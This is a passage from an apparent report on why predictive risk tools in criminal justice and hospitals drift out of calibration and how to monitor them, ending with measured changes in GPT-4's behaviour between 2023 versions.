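Agencies can shorten the wait with Ohlin's method from Illinois, which estimates final outcomes from first-year ones. The PATTERN figures show why he calculated a separate ratio for each score group. Among all men, 28.5% reoffended within one year and 46.8% within three, a ratio of 1.64. But the rates were 15.9% and 31.4% in the low-risk group, a ratio of 1.97, and 53.9% and 77.5% in the high-risk group, a ratio of 1.44. Applying 1.64 to everyone would give estimates of 26% for the low-risk group, about 5 points too low, and 88% for the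 high-risk group, about 11 points too high. With separate ratios, agencies can estimate three-year rates after one year, as long as the timing of arrests does not change.

### The number of cases

A finding also needs enough people behind it. Suppose that 20% of released defendants used to miss court, and the true rate has fallen to 15%. A county wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the *power* of the test) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of people it needs in each of the two periods is:

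(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures the chance variation in the two rates. The divisor is the square of the change to be detected, so detecting a smaller change takes many more people. To detect a fall from 20% to 17.5%, the county would need about 3,800 people in each period.

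A county that releases 300 defendants a year would have a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall to 15% from a single year of cases. Pooling three years would give it 900 defendants but add two years to the timetable above, so the finding would arrive six years after the first case. A quick local study would therefore most likely find no significant change, and officials may mistake this for evidence that the score still works.

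A county needs fewer people when it compares its own rate with a forecast from a very large sample. If the 20% forecast has almost no sampling error, about 470 people are enough. The Public Safety Assessment, built from 1.5 million cases, comes close to this. Many counties also have plenty of cases, as Pennington County in South Dakota did with 4,570. But these numbers apply only to one overall rate, not to the rate in each risk group.

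The federal system can detect a change of about one percentage point in men's overall reoffending from one yearly cohort to the next, but some groups are very small. The latest cohort had 96 Asian women, and only one of them had a new arrest for violence within three years, so the review had almost no evidence of how well the violence scale works for this group.

### The institutional causes

Delay and small samples slow revalidation, but some agencies never start it, partly because the task often has no owner and no budget. A court adopts an instrument through a single decision, while revalidation is a recurring job whose first results arrive years later. The First Step Act made the Attorney General responsible for revalidating PATTERN, and Congress set aside about $8.2 million in 2024 for the National Institute of Justice to evaluate programmes and activities under the Act. County courts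 rarely have a designated official or comparable funding.

Work can lapse even when someone is responsible for it, because teams are short-staffed or key people leave. The Bureau planned to have new software by September 2023 to ensure that staff reassessed prisoners on time. Staff shortages and the departure of key people delayed it. In December 2025, officials told GAO that work would start only after the Bureau replaced its main case-management system, which they expected to happen in September 2026. That project is separate from revalidation, but a revalidation programme that depends on two or three specialists is just as vulnerable to staff shortages and departures.

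Revalidation also requires records from separate agencies. For a bail score, an analyst needs scores from the pretrial office, detention dates from the jail, attendance from the court and new arrests from the police or the state. These agencies may use different identifiers, so someone has to match people across files. In the Chicago study, researchers matched participants to state arrest records by name and date of birth, which can miss people whose names changed or were misspelled, and Illinois records leave out arrests in other states. When a match is missed, the person appears to have had no new arrests, so poor matching makes a score appear to overpredict.

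A single agency can have the same problem. According to GAO, one set of the Bureau's data fields appeared to show that staff had assessed only 38% of new prisoners' educational needs within 30 days. Officials said that staff had generally done the work on time but recorded it in a different field, which an analyst outside the Bureau could not have known.

Officials may also believe that someone else has already validated the tool. A vendor or foundation publishes a national validation, and a court that adopts the tool cites it. Weights estimated from a million cases are more reliable than any that a small county could produce for itself. But a forecast can be right on average and still be wrong in most places, and the Colorado tool's forecasts of new offences were much more accurate in Mesa County than in Denver. The national developer could sensibly estimate the weights while each court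 checks the failure rates, which takes far fewer cases. A national validation also cannot detect drift that occurs after it is done.

Even when agencies review a tool, they often have no rule for acting on the results. The history of PATTERN suggests how much this matters. Everyone agreed that a scoring error was an error, and the Bureau corrected its forms. The racial gaps are a matter of degree, and the Act sets no numerical target, telling officials only to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible". The gaps for Black men and women grew between the last two reviews, and no new version followed. These gaps are also harder to fix than a scoring error, because no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness at once when groups reoffend at different rates. The National Institute of Justice has brought in another statistical consultant and is exploring the use of reconviction data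 in place of arrest data. In January 2026 it was still too soon to know whether the Institute could obtain and use those data.

A threshold would help most if the agency wrote it down before seeing the results. For example, a court could commit to recalibrating within six months if the observed rate in any risk group of at least 900 people differed from the forecast by more than 5 points. The minimum size of the difference matters as much as the statistical test. An agency that ran an independent test at the 5% level every year would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, and each alarm would cost money and reduce trust.

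The last cause is that officials rarely face consequences for using an outdated score. When an instrument underpredicts risk, the court releases people who go on to fail, and someone notices. When it overpredicts, the court detains people who would have succeeded, but nobody can observe what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Falling arrest rates lead to overprediction, which suggests that lapses should last longest when forecasts are most inflated. This is an inference from incentives, and the New York dates are consistent with it but don't prove it.

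Outdated weights in PATTERN harm the prisoners it scores. On the men's general scale, 29% of men who did not reoffend within three years were in the medium or high group. That share was 41% among the Black men and 19% among the white men. Part of that gap would remain under perfect calibration, because the groups reoffend at different rates overall. But if an outdated weight moves a man from low to medium risk, he can lose about 60 days of credit for every year he serves, and he must petition the warden before the Bureau will apply the credit he has. The staff who run the assessment lose nothing, and they may not be able to notice a problem. One staff member GAO interviewed did not know which factors went into the score. Bureau officials told GAO that automation made it unnecessary for staff to demonstrate competence in the assessments, although the Act requires them to do so twice a year.

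### A stale score against an unaided judge

A court could reply that an old instrument may still be better than a judge with no instrument. The evidence from Illinois and Chicago partly supports this, because the rankings there held up better than the predicted rates.

The value of a surviving ranking depends on how the court uses it. In the earlier example, 3,000 defendants fall into three equal groups with forecasts of 10%, 30% and 50%, and the odds of failure have since halved in each group. If the jail has 1,000 places and the court fills them from the top of the ranking, it detains the highest-risk group, of whom 333 would have failed. The stale score is still useful here, because a judge who chose 1,000 people at random would detain, on average, only 187 who would have failed.

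But if the court detains everyone with a forecast risk above 25%, it also detains the middle group, whose true risk is now below 18%. A judge who released most of that group without seeing a score would follow the court's policy more closely than one who relied on the instrument. The reply works when a ranking is used to allocate a fixed number of places, but not when risk is judged against a fixed cut-off, which is how most instruments assign their risk labels.

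In their New York study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a new algorithm, which they trained and tested on cases from the same years. The city was still using its 2003 instrument, which was five to ten years old by then. The results show that a new algorithm could improve on the decisions of judges who had an older score available, which is an argument for updating instruments.

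Judges can also adapt to changes that a fixed score leaves out. A judge who sees attendance rise after the court starts sending text reminders can take this into account the next morning, while the score's points stay the same until someone revises them. But judges sometimes adapt badly, and they may overreact to a single notorious failure. A court can find out whether they do better than the old score only by collecting the outcomes that a revalidation would need anyway. A stale score may still help, which is a good reason to keep using it during the check but not to delay the check.

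### What agencies would have to collect

In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, set out what such a check requires. Its *Requirement 10* would make each jurisdiction responsible for evaluating, monitoring and auditing its risk tools after deployment. Courts would collect data on pretrial decisions and their outcomes, and on individual judges' decisions before and after an intervention. Analysts could then see whether a tool changed judges' decisions, which a study of its accuracy cannot show. The Partnership also called for better data on discrimination at various points in the justice system.

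Its proposals address several causes of lapse. Legislatures and courts would provide money and statistical expertise when they mandate or buy a tool, so revalidation has a budget from the start. Reviews would be local, because crime, policing and the habits of judges and clerks vary by place. An independent outside body would oversee the audits, with members including statisticians, defenders, prosecutors, judges, civil rights organisations, and people who are or have been in prison. The public could comment on the methods, and published versions would protect the privacy of the people in the data. PATTERN's reviews meet only part of this standard, since the consultants work under contract to the department that runs the prisons.

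When some members of the Partnership tried to assess California's pretrial risk legislation, they found inadequate data on people in jail awaiting trial. They also found no study of how the definitions of low, medium and high risk would affect the number of people held.

*Requirement 10* calls for audits "on a regular basis" but does not specify how often to conduct them, or what level of error would require an agency to act. A court could therefore comply by publishing a review every ten years without making any changes. The threshold described above and a fixed date for each new cohort would solve most of this problem.

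Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny improves the data. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2023), an earlier report on the same system, found that the Bureau had no reliable data on whether staff completed assessments on time. By 2026 the Bureau had improved its records enough for auditors to measure this, and they found that staff had completed only about 75% of 57,902 initial risk assessments within the required 28 days.

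## What carries over to predictive systems in other fields

Hospitals avoid several of the problems that delay revalidation in courts and prisons. One electronic record usually holds both the facts a model uses and the outcome it predicts. Many outcomes are known within days, and a large hospital group sees more patients in a week than a small county sees defendants in ten years. Hospitals are therefore a good place to test whether the pattern in the parole tables, which still ranked people by risk after their predicted rates had become inaccurate, also occurs outside criminal justice.

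### Drift in hospital models

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Each model estimated a patient's chance of sudden kidney damage during the stay. The methods ranged from ordinary regression to random forests and neural networks. The researchers then applied the unchanged models to admissions in each of the next nine years.

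All seven kidney injury models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overpredicted risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). That fall alone would make a forecast fitted to 2003 data about 24% too high by 2012. Patients also became older and more often diabetic, which may have raised the forecasts while the true rate fell.

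Overprediction stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network but grew in the regression models. Davis and colleagues linked the general overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the gap between methods to changes in how strongly particular facts predicted injury. Machine learning methods do not always have this advantage over regression. Davis (2017) found in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* that one form of penalised regression drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting death within 30 days of admission. In Chicago, four methods produced similar overprediction.

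Other medical models show the same split between ranking and rates. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death after heart surgery. The tooth-loss model in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* uses national survey data. The emergency model in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* forecasts how many emergency patients will need a bed.

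| Model | Period | AUC | Predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE | 2001–2011 | 0.79 to 0.85, with no steady decline | 37% too high, then 171% too high |
| Severe tooth loss | 2016–2024 | 0.864, then 0.850 | Accurate, then 27% too high |
| Emergency admission | Training 2016–17, use 2018–23 | 0.860, then 0.875 | Wrong by 0.04 beds a day, then by 7.4 |

The average death rate predicted by EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. These changes would have raised the average score while lowering the risk for any given type of patient.

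The error grew by about 7% a year for EuroSCORE and 3% for tooth loss, and the kidney injury rate fell by 2.4% a year. The 4% a year from Illinois and Chicago is within that range. But researchers tend to publish on models that drift, so these three are not a fair sample of hospital models.

A deployed model's ranking of cases can worsen as well as its calibration. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Calibration slopes began near 1 and fell to between 0.69 and 0.89 after the first six months. A score built on CT and MRI images had the smallest fall in slope but the largest fall in AUC, from 0.86 to 0.79. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because the systems are anonymous and come from a single organisation. If it is typical, a hospital model can deteriorate in months by as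 much as the Chicago models did over a decade of birth years.

A model's performance can also be more stable than its individual weights. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compares intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between a patient's characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. Yet the model ranked later patients by risk as well as it had ranked earlier ones, and its calibration slope stayed near 1. Only the calibration intercept moved, because some changes in the weights cancelled others. A list of changed weights, like the one from Chicago, is therefore weak evidence that a model needs refitting, and a test on recent outcomes is better evidence.

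### A national score with less accurate flags

The VA's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Staff use it to find high-risk patients among more than five million people. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the score each December, followed outcomes to the next March, and counted the top tenth of scores as high risk.

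| Scores from December | Average forecast | Patients with the event | High-risk patients with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

The researchers found no significant drift up to 2018 but a marked decline by 2020, with 18,288 more false positives. The AUC remained stable, but forecasts for the riskiest patients became miscalibrated.

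The fall in the event rate explains nearly all of the decline in correct flags. In both the first year and the last, the score flagged about 48% of the patients who had the event, so it ranked patients about as well as before. If a tool always flags a tenth of patients and always catches 48% of events, the share of its flags that are correct falls in proportion to the event rate. Multiplying 18.3% by 2.97/3.76, the ratio of the unrounded event rates, gives 14.5%, and the observed figure was 14.3%.

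Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing only partly fits that explanation. The largest drop, from 18.5% to 15.7%, came with the December 2019 scores, and most of their 90-day window passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The researchers compared 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so this drop falls between their two shorter periods.

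Care for flagged patients may have prevented some events after the VA put this version of the score into use in January 2019, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Between the 2018 and 2019 scores, published event counts fell by about 15% among flagged patients and by about 24% among the rest, whereas successful targeting would have produced a larger fall among flagged patients.

Hospital admission is also a proxy label. Some sick people stayed away from hospitals in 2020 and so were counted as healthy, much as reoffenders whom the police did not catch are counted as not having reoffended. A lower admission rate may therefore overstate how far the need for care had fallen.

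The VA also tracked how many high-risk patients received palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. The share barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020. Among those who received it, however, the proportion who were neither hospitalized nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. These patients may still have benefited from the care, but officials who watched only the overall share would not have known that the group receiving it had changed.

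### Poor from the start or decayed

A model that performs badly today may have decayed or may never have worked well. The difference matters when a hospital is deciding whether to recalibrate the model or replace it.

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model's standard alert caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of alerts were correct.

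Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old version of the sepsis model with its 2022 replacement on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Both versions scored the same patients at the same time, so a change in the patients cannot fully explain the gap, although the old version might have lost some accuracy since 2018.

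The design of Epic's original sepsis model suggests that most of its weakness was present at launch. It used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. Wong and colleagues also point to outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria and to poor transfer between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own reports. A local test before launch could have exposed the problem. In August 2025, nearly three years after the replacement appeared, more than 100 organisations still used the original.

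A model's performance can also decay after launch. Early in the pandemic, alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose by 43% and staff temporarily switched it off, according to Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. The model had stayed the same while its patients changed. A hospital can distinguish this kind of drift from a flaw in the original design only if it measured the model's performance on its own patients at launch. Results that were poor from the start point to the design, while results that were good at launch and are poor now point to drift.

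### How an alert changes its own labels

A sepsis alert can also alter the evidence that hospitals use to judge it. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition, under which a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's organ function worsens by a set amount around the same time. A culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics in the record count as evidence that doctors suspected an infection.

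Suppose a hospital records sepsis when a patient has organ failure and doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet this definition if nobody saw the alert. Others in the group have organ failure from heart disease. Because of the alert, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for some of them as a precaution, and 10 now meet the definition without having sepsis. Early antibiotics also prevent organ damage in 5 of the original 20, so those 5 no longer meet it. The record would then contain 25 correct alerts instead of 20. If treatment had prevented 15 cases instead of 5, it would contain only 15, and the model would appear less accurate because care had improved.

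Missed cases are even harder to count. When clinicians don't suspect a patient's infection, they don't order a culture, so the patient can't be labeled septic in the record. This is a medical version of the selective labels problem in bail.

Running a model without showing clinicians its scores removes the effect of its alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the newer version of Epic's sepsis model for 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 on the definition described above, and they detected no drift over about five and a half months. Doctors' own suspicions still influenced the result. When the researchers kept only forecasts made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75.

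The AUC also depended on the choice of definition. It was 0.94 under the definition behind American hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that changed definitions between two checks could therefore record a 0.09 change in AUC with the same model and the same patients.

### A monitoring routine

The routine starts before launch, when the hospital sets a baseline by running the model silently on its own patients. It records the AUC, the forecast and observed rates in each risk group, the share of patients flagged and the share of missing inputs. It corrects any error it finds, so that later checks measure change rather than faults present from the start. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. With sepsis in 2.9% of visits, Mass General Brigham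 reached that number in three to six days. A county that releases 300 defendants a year, of whom 20% miss court, would need roughly two to three years.

The baseline must also define what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers scored Epic's newer model once per hospital stay, and 0.62 when they scored each prediction separately. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means nurses get roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

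The next step is to check the inputs. A computer can do this every day by counting missing and late values and comparing the mix of patients and scores with the baseline. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing and delayed data were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patient population were. For example, if a laboratory starts returning results an hour later, the model may score patients without them. Input checks find such faults quickly but cannot detect a change in risk among patients whose recorded data look the same.

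The hospital then compares forecasts with outcomes, using only cases whose outcomes are complete. For readmission within 30 days of surgery, the January report would leave out operations from the previous 30 days. The delay in Kopanitsa's study ranged from one to three days for transfers to intensive care to as long as eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

#### Control limits and false alarms

Some difference between forecast and outcome is chance, so the hospital needs control limits, the values beyond which it will investigate. Suppose that it performs 1,000 operations a quarter and the model forecasts readmission for 8% of patients. The hospital expects 80 readmissions, with a standard deviation of:

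√(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 8.6

Limits set at two standard deviations are about 63 and 97, and limits set at three are about 54 and 106. If the model is correct, results fall outside the narrower limits about 4.6% of the time and outside the wider ones about 0.27% of the time. If the hospital keeps 20 such charts for different outcomes, wards and patient groups, it makes 80 checks a year. The table shows the expected false alarms and the chance that one chart detects a real fall in readmissions from 8% to 6%.

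| Rule | False alarms a year, one model | False alarms a year, ten models | Fall detected in the first quarter | Fall detected within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each quarter, two standard deviations | 3.6 | 36 | 63% | 98% |
| Each quarter, three standard deviations | 0.2 | 2 | 23% | 65% |
| Latest four quarters together, three standard deviations | 0.2 | 2 | 3% | At least 97% |

With the narrow limits and ten models, staff would investigate a false alarm every ten days and would probably start to ignore alarms. The wide limits on single quarters leave a third of real falls undetected for a year. Pooling four quarters keeps false alarms rare and detects almost every fall within the year, but it reacts slowly. A hospital can reasonably use the pooled rule for gradual drift and a second rule, with very wide limits, for sudden faults.

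In very large systems, random variation is so small that statistical limits flag changes too minor to matter. With five million patients and an event rate of 3.8%, a fall to 3.77% would cross the three-standard-deviation line. Monitoring such a system also requires a minimum practical difference, like the 5-point rule suggested earlier for courts.

An alarm limit must also come from a standard rather than from the results being tested. In their study of loans, Rahman and Tabassum set the limits at the worst fifth of the values that an unchanged model produced over the nine years. This rule raises each alarm in about two of the nine years, whether the model was accurate or badly wrong throughout.

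#### What to do after an alarm

The hospital should first look for a fault in the data feed or a change in how staff record the outcome, since neither calls for a new model. If the error is real, it should try the smallest repair that works. Davis and colleagues automated the choice of repair for three models that predicted complications after surgery. They trained the models on VA operations from 2013 and applied them to almost 1.6 million more up to 2023. A drift detector raised an alarm when calibration worsened and selected the recent cases that reflected the new conditions. They then used a statistical test to choose between leaving the model alone, correcting the intercept, and two broader kinds of recalibration.

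Over ten years the procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. It first recalibrated all three in 2014, a year after the training data. The pneumonia model had already overpredicted by about 8% on held-out cases from 2013, so some of these early recalibrations probably corrected an initial error, like the one in the federal parole score.

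Overall accuracy can improve while the gap between groups widens. Davis and colleagues monitored and updated models for the whole population, then measured the results by race and sex. Some updates restored fairness after it had declined, and others widened the gaps. A hospital therefore needs a separate chart for each group, though the charts will be noisy for small groups such as women, who were only 7.6% of the surgical cases in 2013.

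How often to repair a model is less settled, and Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration outperformed the other strategies it tested. But refitting more often may bring little benefit. In the emergency admission study, the AUC was 0.892 with quarterly refitting and 0.893 with half-yearly refitting.

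Recalibration cannot fix a tool when decisions depend on rank, as with the VA's CAN score, because the same tenth of patients stays at the top. The VA would have to refit the model or flag fewer people. Kolla and colleagues tried removing the inputs that had shifted most, but that did not help either.

A model should be withdrawn when it does no better than a simple rule or unaided staff, or when its inputs fail and nobody can quickly fix them. The hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts during the pandemic withdrew them temporarily. Switching a model off is safe only if staff can still do the task without it, so a hospital should plan for that before launch.

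### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

When outcomes take months, a maintainer may want an estimate sooner. Each of the usual methods replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

| Method | What the maintainer does | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Reweights old cases with known outcomes to match today's patients | People with the same facts have the same risk as before |
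| Forecast-based estimation | Counts each forecast as a fraction of an event | The forecasts are still calibrated |
| Label shift estimation | Finds the base rate that best explains today's mix of scores | People with the event, and people without it, look as they did before |
| Operational signals | Tracks missing and late inputs | Errors will come with the same data faults as in the past |

Forecast-based estimation is the easiest method to run. If ten flagged patients each have a forecast of 30%, the maintainer expects three events and estimates that 30% of the flags are correct. Using this method to check calibration is circular, because it assumes the forecasts are calibrated.

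CAN's average forecast was 3.9% for both December 2018 and December 2019, so a forecast-based estimate would have shown no change, but the actual event rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. Importance weighting would probably have missed the fall too.

Operational signals require fewer assumptions about risk but are less informative. For example, a rise in missing data does not show how wrong the forecasts have become. All four methods are most useful for deciding when to collect outcomes early, such as by having a clinician review the charts of 200 recent patients.

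### Automatic updating and feedback

Some models monitor and update themselves without human involvement. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients that checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new patients, and updated when the error passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the original versions through several waves of the pandemic.

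Refitting is dangerous when a model's own alerts influence the outcomes it trains on, because each update can then raise the next recorded rate, as in the earlier example of closer supervision. Suppose that 5% of patients with heart failure would meet the sepsis definition without alerts, that precautionary treatment causes another quarter of the alerted patients to meet it, and that the share of patients who receive an alert is twice the average forecast. Quarterly refits would raise a correct forecast of 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and eventually toward a performatively stable 10%. The drift alarms would stop as the forecast came to match the recorded rate, and the hospital's charts would make each refit look like a successful repair.

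Short training windows speed this up. With a window of 2,000 patients that moves 500 at a time, four updates remove every case from before the model's launch, so the window no longer includes evidence of what happened without alerts. Van Calster and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which effective treatment makes correct forecasts look too high and an automatic update would lower them.

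A hospital can protect itself by running the original model silently for comparison, recording who received an alert, and either withholding alerts in a small random sample or introducing them ward by ward. A person should also examine why outcomes changed before the hospital accepts an update. This check takes little work, since even the most frequently corrected surgical model needed only six updates in ten years.

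### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan. The Act treats several predictive systems as high-risk, including some that estimate reoffending or triage emergency patients. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Because Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, it did not yet require anyone to monitor a reoffending score in October 2026.

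The delay may have a lasting effect. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private provider could therefore avoid the duty by leaving an old model unchanged, the same practice that let criminal risk instruments become outdated.

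American federal agencies already have a duty to monitor some of the AI systems they use. Rao and colleagues cite the continuous monitoring requirements in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless an official grants a waiver. The federal prisons' PATTERN score seems to fit the definition, and the VA's CAN score may. The memorandum does not bind county courts or private hospitals.

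The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules that deal more with correcting drift than with detecting it. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it significantly changes a medical device. Congress created an exception in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on applying it to AI in December 2024. The manufacturer can choose to submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. For example, a plan could allow yearly recalibration on data from recent patients.

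None of these three sets a control limit. Kolla and colleagues suggested in 2025 that regulators could define how much drift is acceptable and require regular audits for recertification. Until regulators do, the organisation that built or uses a model decides how inaccurate it can become before someone must act.

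## How general-purpose AI systems change and how they are watched

A bail score stays fixed between revisions, so when its forecasts go wrong, a maintainer can look for the cause in the defendants, the police or the courts. A chatbot can also go wrong because its provider changed it overnight, possibly without telling users. Anyone who monitors a general-purpose system therefore has to track changes in the system as well as in the conditions where it is used, without a single recorded outcome, such as a missed hearing, to measure the effects of either.

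Several parts of a general-purpose AI system can change separately. The central part is a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, then adjust how it answers in a cheaper stage called *fine-tuning*, which they repeat for new versions. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Serving software runs the model on the provider's computers and picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. Many systems also use tools, such as a search engine.

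| What can change | Who changes it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer | GPT-4 in 2023; GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| System prompt | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | Claude Code in April 2026 |
| Serving software | Whoever runs the servers | Claude in August and September 2025 |
| Connected tools | Whoever maintains the tool or the link to it | A question-answering program built on GPT-4 in 2023 |
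| Users and their tasks | The public | People asking ChatGPT for personal advice, by 2025 |

Only the change in users and tasks is the kind of dataset shift that courts face. Companies make the other changes themselves and could log all of them, yet Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, twice took weeks to trace a drop in quality to its own changes.

### Changed answers from GPT-4

In 2023, OpenAI offered programmers two versions of its GPT-4 model, one from March and one from June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The table shows seven of their eight tasks.

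| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count numbers with a special property in a range | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answer opinion-poll questions | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Respond to sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Solve easy programming problems | Code passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
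| Answer questions that need several searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sit a US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prompt for the prime-number task included an instruction to think step by step. In March GPT-4 wrote out its working, averaging 638 characters per answer. In June it wrote about 4 characters, usually just "No", and called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime). Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so it was right about half the time. Meanwhile, the older GPT-3.5 model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

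Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability, though many readers had concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. A model acquires its capabilities in the first, expensive stage of training, which developers do not repeat, while later fine-tuning can bring out or suppress them. The first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite ones. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and judged both equally bad at the task.

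Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that spots easy factors and calls everything else prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' numbers and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June version no longer did even this when given the same prompt, but it might still have been able to with a different one.

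The programming task shows the difference between behaviour and capability more clearly. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the website that checked the answers rejected them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, June's success rate was 70%, against 52% in March. With only 50 problems, chance may account for part of that rise. The June code was no worse, but nine in ten of GPT-4's answers would have failed in a company's software that ran them directly.

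In the search task, the link between the model and its tools was faulty from the start. The researchers used LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs around language models, which required each reply to follow a fixed format. In one example, the March version found the right answer but ignored the format, so the toolkit returned an error. A change to either the model or the toolkit could have fixed or broken the program, and testing the model alone would not have shown either effect.

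Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability, because people build their work around prompts that suit one version. Later in 2023, they listed prompt sensitivity, where a result may reflect the wording of a question more than the model, among the hard problems of evaluation. But a fixed set of prompts is still the right test for a company that uses those prompts every day.

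A small change in an average can also hide a larger change in individual answers. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of the answers were different because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. Some disagreement is random, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues measured this by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion poll. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while the two versions disagreed with each other on 27%. Monitors need repeat runs like these to separate real changes from random variation, which is also why hospitals need control limits.

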